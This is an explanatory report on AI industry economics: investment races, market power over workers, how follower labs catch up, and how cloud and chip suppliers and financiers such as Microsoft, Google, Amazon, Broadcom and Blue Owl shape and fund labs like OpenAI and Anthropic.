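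*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times where demand is less elastic (lower prices bring in fewer extra sales). These estimates depend on the model's assumption that a few winners take most of the market. The BIS presents this assumption as something firms may believe, and firms with that belief will race even if it turns out to be wrong.

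A commentary summarised in Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that private investment in AI is too low from society's point of view. According to the commentary, AI models lack the monopolistic network effects of earlier platforms, so much of their value goes to the rest of the economy instead of their developers, and private investors ignore that benefit.

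A firm in a contest counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain, although society gains little from the transfer. It also ignores the benefits it creates for its users. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but those benefits to users don't protect investors from a loss.

A winner-takes-all race can also keep the number of firms small. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) studies such a race, in which the losers also have to pay for their research. Only the most competitive teams enter this race, because weaker teams expect to spend money and lose.

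### What market power could do to workers

If only a few AI suppliers survive, the effects could reach beyond the companies that buy from them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) modelled an economy that imports AI from a foreign supplier with market power. They found that workers who lose their jobs to AI could suffer a "double harm", with their real wages falling when AI arrives at a low price and again if the supplier uses its market power to raise that price.

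Suppose a service costs $100 per unit to provide, with $60 going to workers whom AI can replace and $40 to workers it can't. AI can do the first group's work for $5. If AI suppliers compete, the cost of the service falls to about $45.

A monopolist can instead charge almost $60 for the AI, because employers will switch if they save even a little. The displaced workers then crowd into other jobs and their wages fall, say by 20 percent. The old method would now cost only $40 + $48 = $88, so the monopolist has to lower its price to just under $48 to keep employers from going back to it. The service ends up costing about $88 instead of $45. The buyers' small saving comes entirely from lower wages, and the supplier keeps the gain from the technology itself. This hypothetical example simplifies the original model but follows its logic.

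In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, expensive AI usually doesn't protect workers from being replaced. Employers either adopt AI fully or not at all, so a somewhat higher price doesn't make them rehire anyone. It does raise the price of what the AI-using companies sell, which the displaced workers also have to buy.

The supplier can charge companies a usage fee for each unit of AI and a separate access fee. Usage fees raise the cost of production, while access fees mean fewer companies can afford to operate, so customers have less choice. If a government caps one fee, the supplier can raise the other.

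The result depends on several assumptions:

- The supplier's profits leave the country. This suits countries that import AI better than the United States, although the authors think it may also approximate a country where few people share in the profits.
- The displaced workers all move into a part of the economy where extra workers add less and less. If other industries can use them productively, their wages fall less.
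- Skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other fairly easily in that other part of the economy. If employers there need the two in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price may cushion unskilled workers or even help them.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large the harm would be. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a different conclusion about the short run. They find that an AI company mainly concerned with keeping the labour market stable should charge more than the profit-maximising price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

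The disagreement is probably about timing. A high price can protect workers while employers are still deciding whether to adopt AI, but it does little to help them once the jobs are gone. Lehr and Restrepo also find that a company that values general welfare as well as profit should price closer to its costs.

### How followers keep up

Goldstein and Salib think this kind of lasting market power is unlikely. They accept that only a few firms can afford to build the world's best model, but they argue that matching it six months later is cheap and that followers will keep doing so indefinitely. They cite DeepSeek's V3, which followed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

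Part of their argument rests on the scaling laws. Performance improves with compute according to a power law, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute used so far. If a model's error were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12 percent higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

Small differences in accuracy can still matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time does so only 13 percent of the time. Customers who use AI for such work may have good reason to pay for the best model.

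Better algorithms also help followers, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If they cut it threefold every year, a follower that waited six months would need about 42 percent less compute (1 − 1/√3). A $10 billion model would still be expensive, so followers need other ways to save money.

One of these is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader has already worked out how to solve a problem, so the follower only has to collect good answers and train on them. An early example is Alpaca, an open model trained on the outputs of a closed one. But distillation works only while followers have access to the leader's model, and the leader can restrict that access or keep its best model for its own use.

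Open-weight models spread these savings further, since anyone can adapt a model that somebody else paid to train. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. It adds that leading firms are trying harder to protect their capabilities, so the pattern may not last. Somebody also has to pay for open models. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising.

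Goldstein and Salib argue that labs now improve their models mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with answers that a computer can check. A lab with fewer users can therefore make up for its lack of user data by building good practice environments. This weakens the leading firms' advantage in data, but it may strengthen their advantage in computing power. Vipra and Korinek had already pointed out that developers need more computing power when they replace human data with simulations or synthetic data.

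Customers can also switch between labs. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, had 69 percent of the generative AI market. By 2026 Anthropic was probably ahead of OpenAI in sales to businesses, so OpenAI's early lead did not lock in business customers. Habit may be stronger among the general public, and OpenAI still has around a billion users there.

Fast followers keep prices down, but they also make frontier models harder to finance. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion and earns $1.5 billion a month after running costs until a cheaper equivalent appears. The lab needs almost seven months to recover its money. If followers catch up in four months, it recovers only $6 billion.

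Goldstein and Salib accept that some market power may be necessary to reward innovation, and would leave the market alone for now. Like Vipra and Korinek, they expect few firms at the frontier and many behind it. The two pairs disagree mainly about how much market power the leaders get from being a few months ahead. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, so they say little about the suppliers that leaders and followers both depend on.

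### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. A lab with a better internal model can use it to develop the next one faster. Korinek and Vipra call this the "intelligence feedback loop" and argue that it may allow the leader to keep pulling away, as long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might give its owner a large monopoly.

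Faster progress can widen the gap in capability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If capability doubles at regular intervals, the leader's advantage is:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every year, a leader four months ahead is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. If AI research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. These numbers are hypothetical too, and no agreed measure of AI capability is precise enough for such a comparison.

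The followers' lag behind the leader would probably grow if the leader kept its best model private, because followers could neither distil it nor use it for their own research. The lag could shrink if the leader reached harder problems first while followers copied the easier steps. Automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas, so a follower with a lot of compute might overtake a leader with a better model.

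Trailing firms may also have a stronger incentive to innovate than the leader, according to economic models cited in *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A leader's new product partly replaces its existing sales, while a trailing firm's new product takes sales from other firms. This difference shrinks if the leader expects a breakthrough to put it permanently out of its rivals' reach, because it then has much more to lose by slowing down.

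So far, AI assistance hasn't given any lab a lasting lead. Google reported in 2024 that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code, yet other labs remained competitive. In 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones by Epoch AI's measure. But that comparison doesn't rule out a larger gap between the models that labs use internally and those available to everyone else, which matters most for the feedback loop.

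## How do cloud and chip companies influence AI labs they do not own?

Cloud and chip companies influence AI labs mainly by controlling things the labs need and can't quickly replace, such as computing capacity, money and access to customers.

When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no board seat, so it couldn't stop the dismissal. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

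### What the contract terms do

An exclusivity clause stops a lab from buying compute elsewhere or selling its models through another cloud. The supplier can then offer worse terms without losing the customer, at least until the contract ends.

A minimum spending commitment also discourages a lab from moving work to another supplier. Suppose a lab has promised a cloud company $10 billion a year, and a rival offers the same capacity for 20 percent less. If the lab moves $4 billion worth of work, it pays the rival $3.2 billion and still owes the first company $10 billion, so its total bill rises to $13.2 billion. The lab can save money by switching only for compute beyond the minimum. In return for the commitment, it gets capacity that the supplier has to deliver, which is valuable during a shortage.

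Some suppliers also take a share of a lab's revenue. If a lab spends 60 percent of its revenue on running its models and pays a supplier 20 percent, the supplier gets half of what remains after running costs. The supplier collects this money even if research spending leaves the lab with a loss.

Other terms give a supplier a say in the lab's decisions or access to its technical information. A consent right lets the supplier block a particular decision, such as selling the lab to a competitor, while a consultation right only lets it comment beforehand. Access to technical information helps the supplier plan its data centres and may also help it build competing models.

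A chip company may not need any of these rights to influence a lab. When demand exceeds supply, it can choose whose order to fill first. A lab that gets its chips six months late could lose its lead. Switching to another kind of chip is slow because engineers have to adapt the lab's software.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The best official evidence on these terms is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to public reports at the time, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

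The agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to demand written answers about a company's business, management and relations with other companies, even when it isn't investigating a breach of the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to all five companies, which supplied information until September. Its staff published their findings in January 2025.

In a 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs gave the cloud companies significant equity and certain rights to share in revenue. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Some agreements also gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, and some gave it influence through board seats or consultation rights. The labs received discounted compute, and more than one partnership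 restricted how the lab could work with other companies.

The internal documents reveal more about what cloud companies learn from their AI partners. One cloud company described what it learned from its partner as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", according to the FTC's summary. According to another document, waiting for the company's own models to mature was risky, and a partnership would teach it the "art" of refining such models more quickly. This is direct evidence that at least one cloud company saw its partner as a source of skills as well as a customer.

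The documents also suggest that large labs have some power over their suppliers. An employee of one cloud company complained that a few big customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount of its scarce chips, and that this was driving "hoarding behavior". These deals may hurt smaller developers, who have no part in them.

The staff combined or anonymised information to protect trade secrets, and blacked out the size of the discounts and the name of the lab whose skills were worth learning. As a result, readers can't tell which company wrote what. The staff also warned that a given term might not apply to every partnership, so a right that only one cloud company held could look like common practice.

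The study contains no allegations of illegal conduct and does not define a market. The harms it discusses are possibilities. For example, the partnerships might lead a cloud company to limit other developers' access to compute. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman within days.

### How Microsoft's hold on OpenAI loosened

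The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI have changed a great deal since the FTC collected its evidence. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In January 2025 it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide it.

Microsoft gave up that right as well when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, which left OpenAI free to choose its next suppliers. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI.

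Until April 2026, outside developers who wanted to build on OpenAI's models through a cloud company still had to use Azure. Microsoft and OpenAI then removed that restriction, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

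Microsoft has therefore lost much of its ability to keep OpenAI away from competitors but has kept most of its financial interest. If the relationship breaks down, the licence still lets Microsoft use OpenAI's technology for years.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in compute contracts signed by OpenAI. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of that and Microsoft for $250 billion, or about a third. These totals include some spending ceilings as well as firm commitments, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed most of its cancellation terms.

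### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine because the company had to file a registration statement, called an S-1, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum payments to the three large cloud companies from the 2 November version of the S-1. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) provides the terms with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

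| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | After such a breach, or for any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
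| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

In the October version of the filing, Google's minimum was about $114.5 billion. In the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to the four companies. That total equals the sum of the three October minimums and the $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI. But the SpaceXAI figure is a ceiling, so Anthropic is committed to paying less than Fortune's wording implies.

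Other purchases and leases bring Anthropic's total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The total excludes an estimated $125–150 billion for compute on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, because the final price depends on delivery and other conditions.

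The Google and Amazon contracts contain a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. The three cloud minimums together come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. Anthropic could afford that in the autumn of 2026, with revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, but it spent 58% of that revenue on compute and infrastructure.

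Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If demand fell, Anthropic would lose income long before its bills shrank, and it might have to ask its suppliers for easier terms. They could ask for shares or exclusivity in return, so the minimums, which give suppliers little influence over Anthropic while demand is strong, could give them a lot in a slump.

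The public record still has gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named each other in only four cases. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai but doesn't name it in the prospectus.

### Funding with conditions

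Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic and have attached conditions to much of the money. Under an agreement from March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Google can defer part of this funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of agreed targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic says it has historically exceeded these targets. Anthropic had drawn none of the additional $20 billion by the end of June.

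Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion in funding to revenue targets. That sum may include the $10 billion Google has already invested. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts. The condition means Anthropic can depend on Google's money least when its sales are weak and it needs the money most.

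Amazon offers to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic in $5 billion installments. Each becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Amazon can therefore use its investment to reward Anthropic for expanding on Amazon's infrastructure.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This is less risky for Amazon than waiting for Anthropic to transfer the money.

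The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. Amazon's remaining loans did not convert into shares because the conversion would have taken it over its limit. But each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants a larger stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected Amazon's stake to be 14.7 percent after the share sale, which is above Amazon's cap.

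Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but few votes. They own Class N shares, which Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026) describes as held primarily by "strategic business partners". These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but generally no votes, while a company belonging to Anthropic's founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. If Amazon or Google sold its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally become voting shares.

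Broadcom, a chip company that helps Google design its TPUs, has a different arrangement. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent. Interest is normally 9 percent a year, or 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with a note and left it to grow for five years, it would owe:

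1 × (1 + 0.09/4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

At 13 percent, it would owe about $1.90 billion. The notes let Anthropic use chips now and pay much later, and let Broadcom make a very large sale to a customer that wants to save its cash. They also make Broadcom a major creditor.

### Selling through a supplier

Many customers buy Anthropic's Claude models through cloud companies. These sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

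In 2025 Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google and paid them roughly $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents per dollar of those sales. These figures come from *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account by 龙 of a Reuters report on an earlier, confidential draft of the filing. If the same rate applied in the first half of 2026, the fees on about $7.8 billion of cloud sales would have been around $1.25 billion.

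In the draft, Anthropic presented these channels as an advantage because the cloud companies' sales teams reach more customers than it could easily reach alone. It also warned of conflicts of interest. The cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google also collect customer payments, and at the end of 2025 they were collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

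A cloud company that wanted to favour its own models could show them to customers first or offer them at a discount. FTC staff listed this steering as a question for future research. But business customers often use several models, and a cloud company that hid a popular one would risk losing customers to a competitor.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also supplies Anthropic with chips, distributes Claude models and owns part of the company. Economists call a stake without control a silent financial interest. Such a stake changes the owner's incentives even if the owner never tells the company what to do.

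Suppose a customer who brings Google $100 of profit switches from Gemini to Claude and is worth the same to Anthropic. Google's 13.7 percent stake in Anthropic recovers about $14 of that loss. If Claude runs on Google's chips and Google earns $30 on that compute, its net loss falls to $56. All of these figures except the stake are hypothetical, but they show why Google has less reason to cut its prices to win the customer back, which could be bad for customers. For the same reason, Google has less to gain from denying Anthropic chips.

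SpaceX is a rival of Anthropic, and the published terms include no comparable stake. The two companies' compute deal was worth $1.25 billion a month in May 2026, according to the share-offering document quoted by Willison (2026). The deal has since grown. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Either side will soon be able to cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic will then be committed to about $9 billion at any given time rather than the full $120.5 billion, and a competitor could take away a large part of Anthropic's computing power in three months.

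SpaceX would lose a lot of income by doing so and would have to find another use for the chips. It is also becoming a supplier to others. According to a news item in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute. Still, if SpaceX needed the chips for its own Grok models, the notice period would leave Anthropic little time to replace them during a shortage.

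### Are the labs satellites of Big Tech?

Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, argues that large technology companies can control AI companies without owning them. In her account, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are satellites. They raise money and do research as separate companies, but they depend on Big Tech's clouds and capital, and Big Tech captures much of the knowledge and profit they produce.

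Much of the evidence fits this account. The FTC documents show a cloud company trying to learn from its partner's work, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology. Anthropic spends more than half its revenue on compute and infrastructure, also pays for distribution, and expected Amazon and Google together to own about 28 percent of it. But large payments to suppliers don't prove that the suppliers are in control. Supermarkets also pay most of their revenue to suppliers, yet some are known for bullying those suppliers.

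The labs' use of several suppliers is harder to reconcile with Rikap's claim, at least if a satellite is supposed to depend on one company. For example, none of Anthropic's three cloud minimums is more than 14 percent of its total commitments. These shares probably understate its dependence on Google's technology, since they exclude the later TPU purchases, and the equipment leased from Broadcom may well be TPUs too.

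The suppliers also do business with more than one lab. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts for Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum commitment leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and sells compute to Anthropic. A lab that has a dispute with one supplier can therefore turn to another that already knows its needs.

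The suppliers also need the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in contracts on AIStockWire's list. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum alone equals about 19 percent of the services that customers have ordered from Amazon's cloud but not yet received. Amazon would find it very costly to drive such a customer into bankruptcy or a lawsuit. But the labs have the most bargaining power before they sign, because once a lab has promised to pay for ten years, it can no longer threaten to take that business elsewhere.

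Anthropic needs its suppliers' money less than it did. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The remaining conditional funding from Google and Amazon, at most $35 billion, is small by comparison. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. These would make it less dependent on cloud companies, but it would still depend on chip suppliers.

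Rikap's claim is therefore more convincing about Big Tech as a group than about any one company's power over a lab. Anthropic can use the competition between Google and Amazon to bargain with each of them, but it still needs at least one of the few companies that sell compute on this scale. Much less is publicly known about how suppliers use their rights than about the rights themselves, so it's hard to say whether any supplier has changed what a leading lab researches or releases.

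Weaker labs have fewer choices. Inflection AI had raised more than a billion dollars from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company but stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

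## Who finances the AI build-out, and what do they get in return?

Hyperscalers paid for the early AI build-out mostly out of their own profits. They now also rely on bond investors, private credit funds and insurers, while the labs have turned to the stock market. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the big technology companies had historically carried much less debt than other American firms. But their spending is now reaching the limits of what their profits can cover.

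*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the computing capacity hyperscalers need will cost about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. More than half of the money would come from outside investors, including about $800 billion from private credit.

### From cash to debt

An ordinary corporate bond is the simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow. The buyer lends to the whole company, so Meta's advertising profits can repay a bond even if one of its data centres loses money. Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). By June 2026, AI accounted for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*. AI also received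 87 percent of venture capital funding.

Private credit to AI-related companies has grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion, and Aldasoro and colleagues expected it to reach $300–600 billion by 2030. That forecast may already be too low. Reuters' *Private credit roundup* (2026) cites a Bank of America analyst's estimate that a single programme to finance Broadcom's chips could carry $370 billion of debt by mid-2029, although private credit funds might not supply all of it.

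Chip companies now organise some of this lending themselves. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Nvidia has the option to guarantee up to $125 billion of it. The $500 billion is a target, so it shouldn't be added to money companies have already raised.

Infrastructure funds, which traditionally own things like toll roads and power lines, raised a record $221 billion in 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role* (2026). Only part of that will go into AI. Insurers also lend. In September 2026, a dozen insurance companies and other institutions provided $2 billion to the developer Vantage for early work on data centres, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers.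 Not Yet* (2026).

### Share sales and state money

Two large share sales raised money that nobody has to repay. SpaceX, which owns the lab formerly called xAI, raised about $85.7 billion in June 2026, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The company sold only about 4 percent of its shares, according to interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO*. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so not all of the money will go to AI.

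Anthropic's public offering in November was larger. It totaled $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), of which about $1.9 billion went to selling shareholders. The total includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, which were not counted in the $81.3 billion reported on the first day of trading.

Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. These chip and cloud companies supplied about 22 percent of the combined $119.5 billion and received the same kind of non-voting shares that Amazon and Google already held.

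OpenAI's main investors include Microsoft and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. MGX, an investment company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, has also bought shares. Fortune (2026) reports that, until recently, most investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money easily from share sales or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. Sovereign funds often invest alongside private ones, so their total contribution is hard to separate.

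### How Meta financed Hyperion

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, with about two gigawatts of planned capacity. The project will cost around $30 billion, but most of the debt will not appear on Meta's balance sheet. The deal works like this:

1. Meta put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, took 80 percent of it and Meta kept 20 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025).
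2. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, a company created for this deal, borrowed $27 billion. The bond manager PIMCO and other investors bought the debt.
3. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus when it opens, probably in 2029. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew until 2049, when the debt matures.
4. Meta's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The owners keep what is left.
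5. If Meta declines to renew a lease, the campus goes up for sale. Meta must pay the difference if the price falls short of an agreed minimum.

Meta said in its announcement that the guarantee in the last step covers the first 16 years of operation and that the payment is capped. Those 16 years include every date on which Meta could decline to renew.

Accounts of Blue Owl's contribution differ. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that it paid about $2.5 billion for its stake, while World Finance's *Is computing power ABS on the horizon to fund AI?* cites $3 billion. According to the companies' statement, reprinted in Fierce Network's *Investment firm to take 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion data center*, Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash and Meta received about $3 billion. The $7 billion may include borrowed money, because Meta said debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital. Van Nieuwerburgh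 calculates that debt makes up roughly 90 percent of the project's value.

Suppose Meta leaves when the lenders are still owed $22 billion, the guaranteed minimum is $24 billion and a buyer pays only $14 billion. Meta would pay the missing $10 billion, the lenders would get all their money back and the owners would share the remaining $2 billion. If Meta's payment were capped at $6 billion, the total would be only $20 billion, so the owners would get nothing and the lenders would lose $2 billion.

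Meta therefore carries much of the risk but owns only a fifth of the campus. The lenders' greatest danger is an AI slump so severe that Meta might be unable to pay either the rent or the guarantee. Standard & Poor's considered that unlikely and rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

The debt carries 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on an ordinary bond. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra interest at over $5 billion over the life of the debt, which Meta will pay through higher rent. In return, Meta can leave the future leases and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now under American accounting rules. He argues that this helps Meta keep the high stock-market valuation of a software company, which is worth far more to it than the extra interest.

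Hyperion is part of a wider pattern that the BIS calls "shadow borrowing". According to the rating agency Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, hyperscalers have about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that commits to buying from that supplier. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip company reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit. But the $10 billion was its own money, so it has in effect spent $4 billion making chips in exchange for a stake in the lab.

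If the lab succeeds, that stake could be worth more than $10 billion. If the lab fails, the chip company writes off the $10 billion and loses $4 billion overall. Meanwhile, investors who look only at the sales figure may overestimate outside demand for chips.

The BIS examined multi-year commitments announced up to April 2026 and found that circular deals made up a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue. Some of these commitments may never turn into payments.

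Defenders of these deals see them as ordinary vendor finance, in which a manufacturer helps customers pay for its products. Carmakers and aircraft makers have done this for decades. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes the company's chips as "revenue-generating assets" that are widely used and transferable, so a lender could hand them to another customer if the borrower failed.

There is also good evidence that demand is real. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in one quarter of 2026, and rental prices for AI chips rose. If demand came mainly from money circulating among suppliers, a lab would have trouble earning that much from its own customers.

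Jonathan Guilford and Karen Kwok, columnists at Reuters Breakingviews, were more sceptical about Nvidia's $500 billion plan. They argued that Nvidia needs Wall Street because its customers can't pay for the build-out from their own balance sheets.

Both sides can be right, because customers may need the chips but still not earn enough in time to repay the loans. In the late 1990s, telecoms-equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to customers who were building networks for the internet. Demand for those networks eventually arrived, but many of the borrowers had gone bankrupt by then.

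### What regulators can't see

The BIS's main complaint about these arrangements, in its annual report, is that their terms are "typically poorly disclosed". The report also warns that companies might pledge the same asset to several lenders. For example, a company could borrow $8 billion against its chips from one lender and $5 billion against the same chips from another. If it then went bankrupt and the chips sold for $9 billion, the lenders would be left $4 billion short. The BIS gives no example of this happening.

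Losses could also spread beyond the lenders on any one deal. Private credit funds and insurers hold the debt of vehicles like Beignet, while banks lend to the funds and provide credit lines to the vehicles. A pension saver may therefore have money in AI through a technology stock, a property fund and an insurance policy without realising it. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that such investments are legally separate but may all lose value if demand for AI disappoints.

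Direct lending funds, the main type of private credit fund, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. Some funds that serve ordinary savers have already had to sell assets because investors wanted their money back. According to Lichtenberg, the BIS official Zhang Tao has warned that an AI slump could spread far more quickly than earlier banking crises, because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private credit funds, which regulators watch less closely than banks.

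Aldasoro and colleagues were less worried in January 2026, calling the risks moderate. They used a narrower definition of AI than the annual report did, and found that AI made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's loans. Spending on American data centres and chip factories was around 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025, and the rise in investment was about half as large as in the dot-com boom. But hyperscalers have increased their spending a lot since then.

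Aldasoro and colleagues also found that lenders and shareholders price AI inconsistently. Private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other companies. Shareholders, meanwhile, were paying prices based on expectations of extraordinary growth, so either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits.

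PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that long-term bonds like Hyperion's have reduced the risk that many data-centre loans will fall due at once, but that chips losing their value before their leases end are still a problem. In June, West (2026) urged the Senate Banking Committee to strengthen oversight before a crisis and claimed that a bailout of the industry was "arguably already underway".

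### What financiers get besides a return

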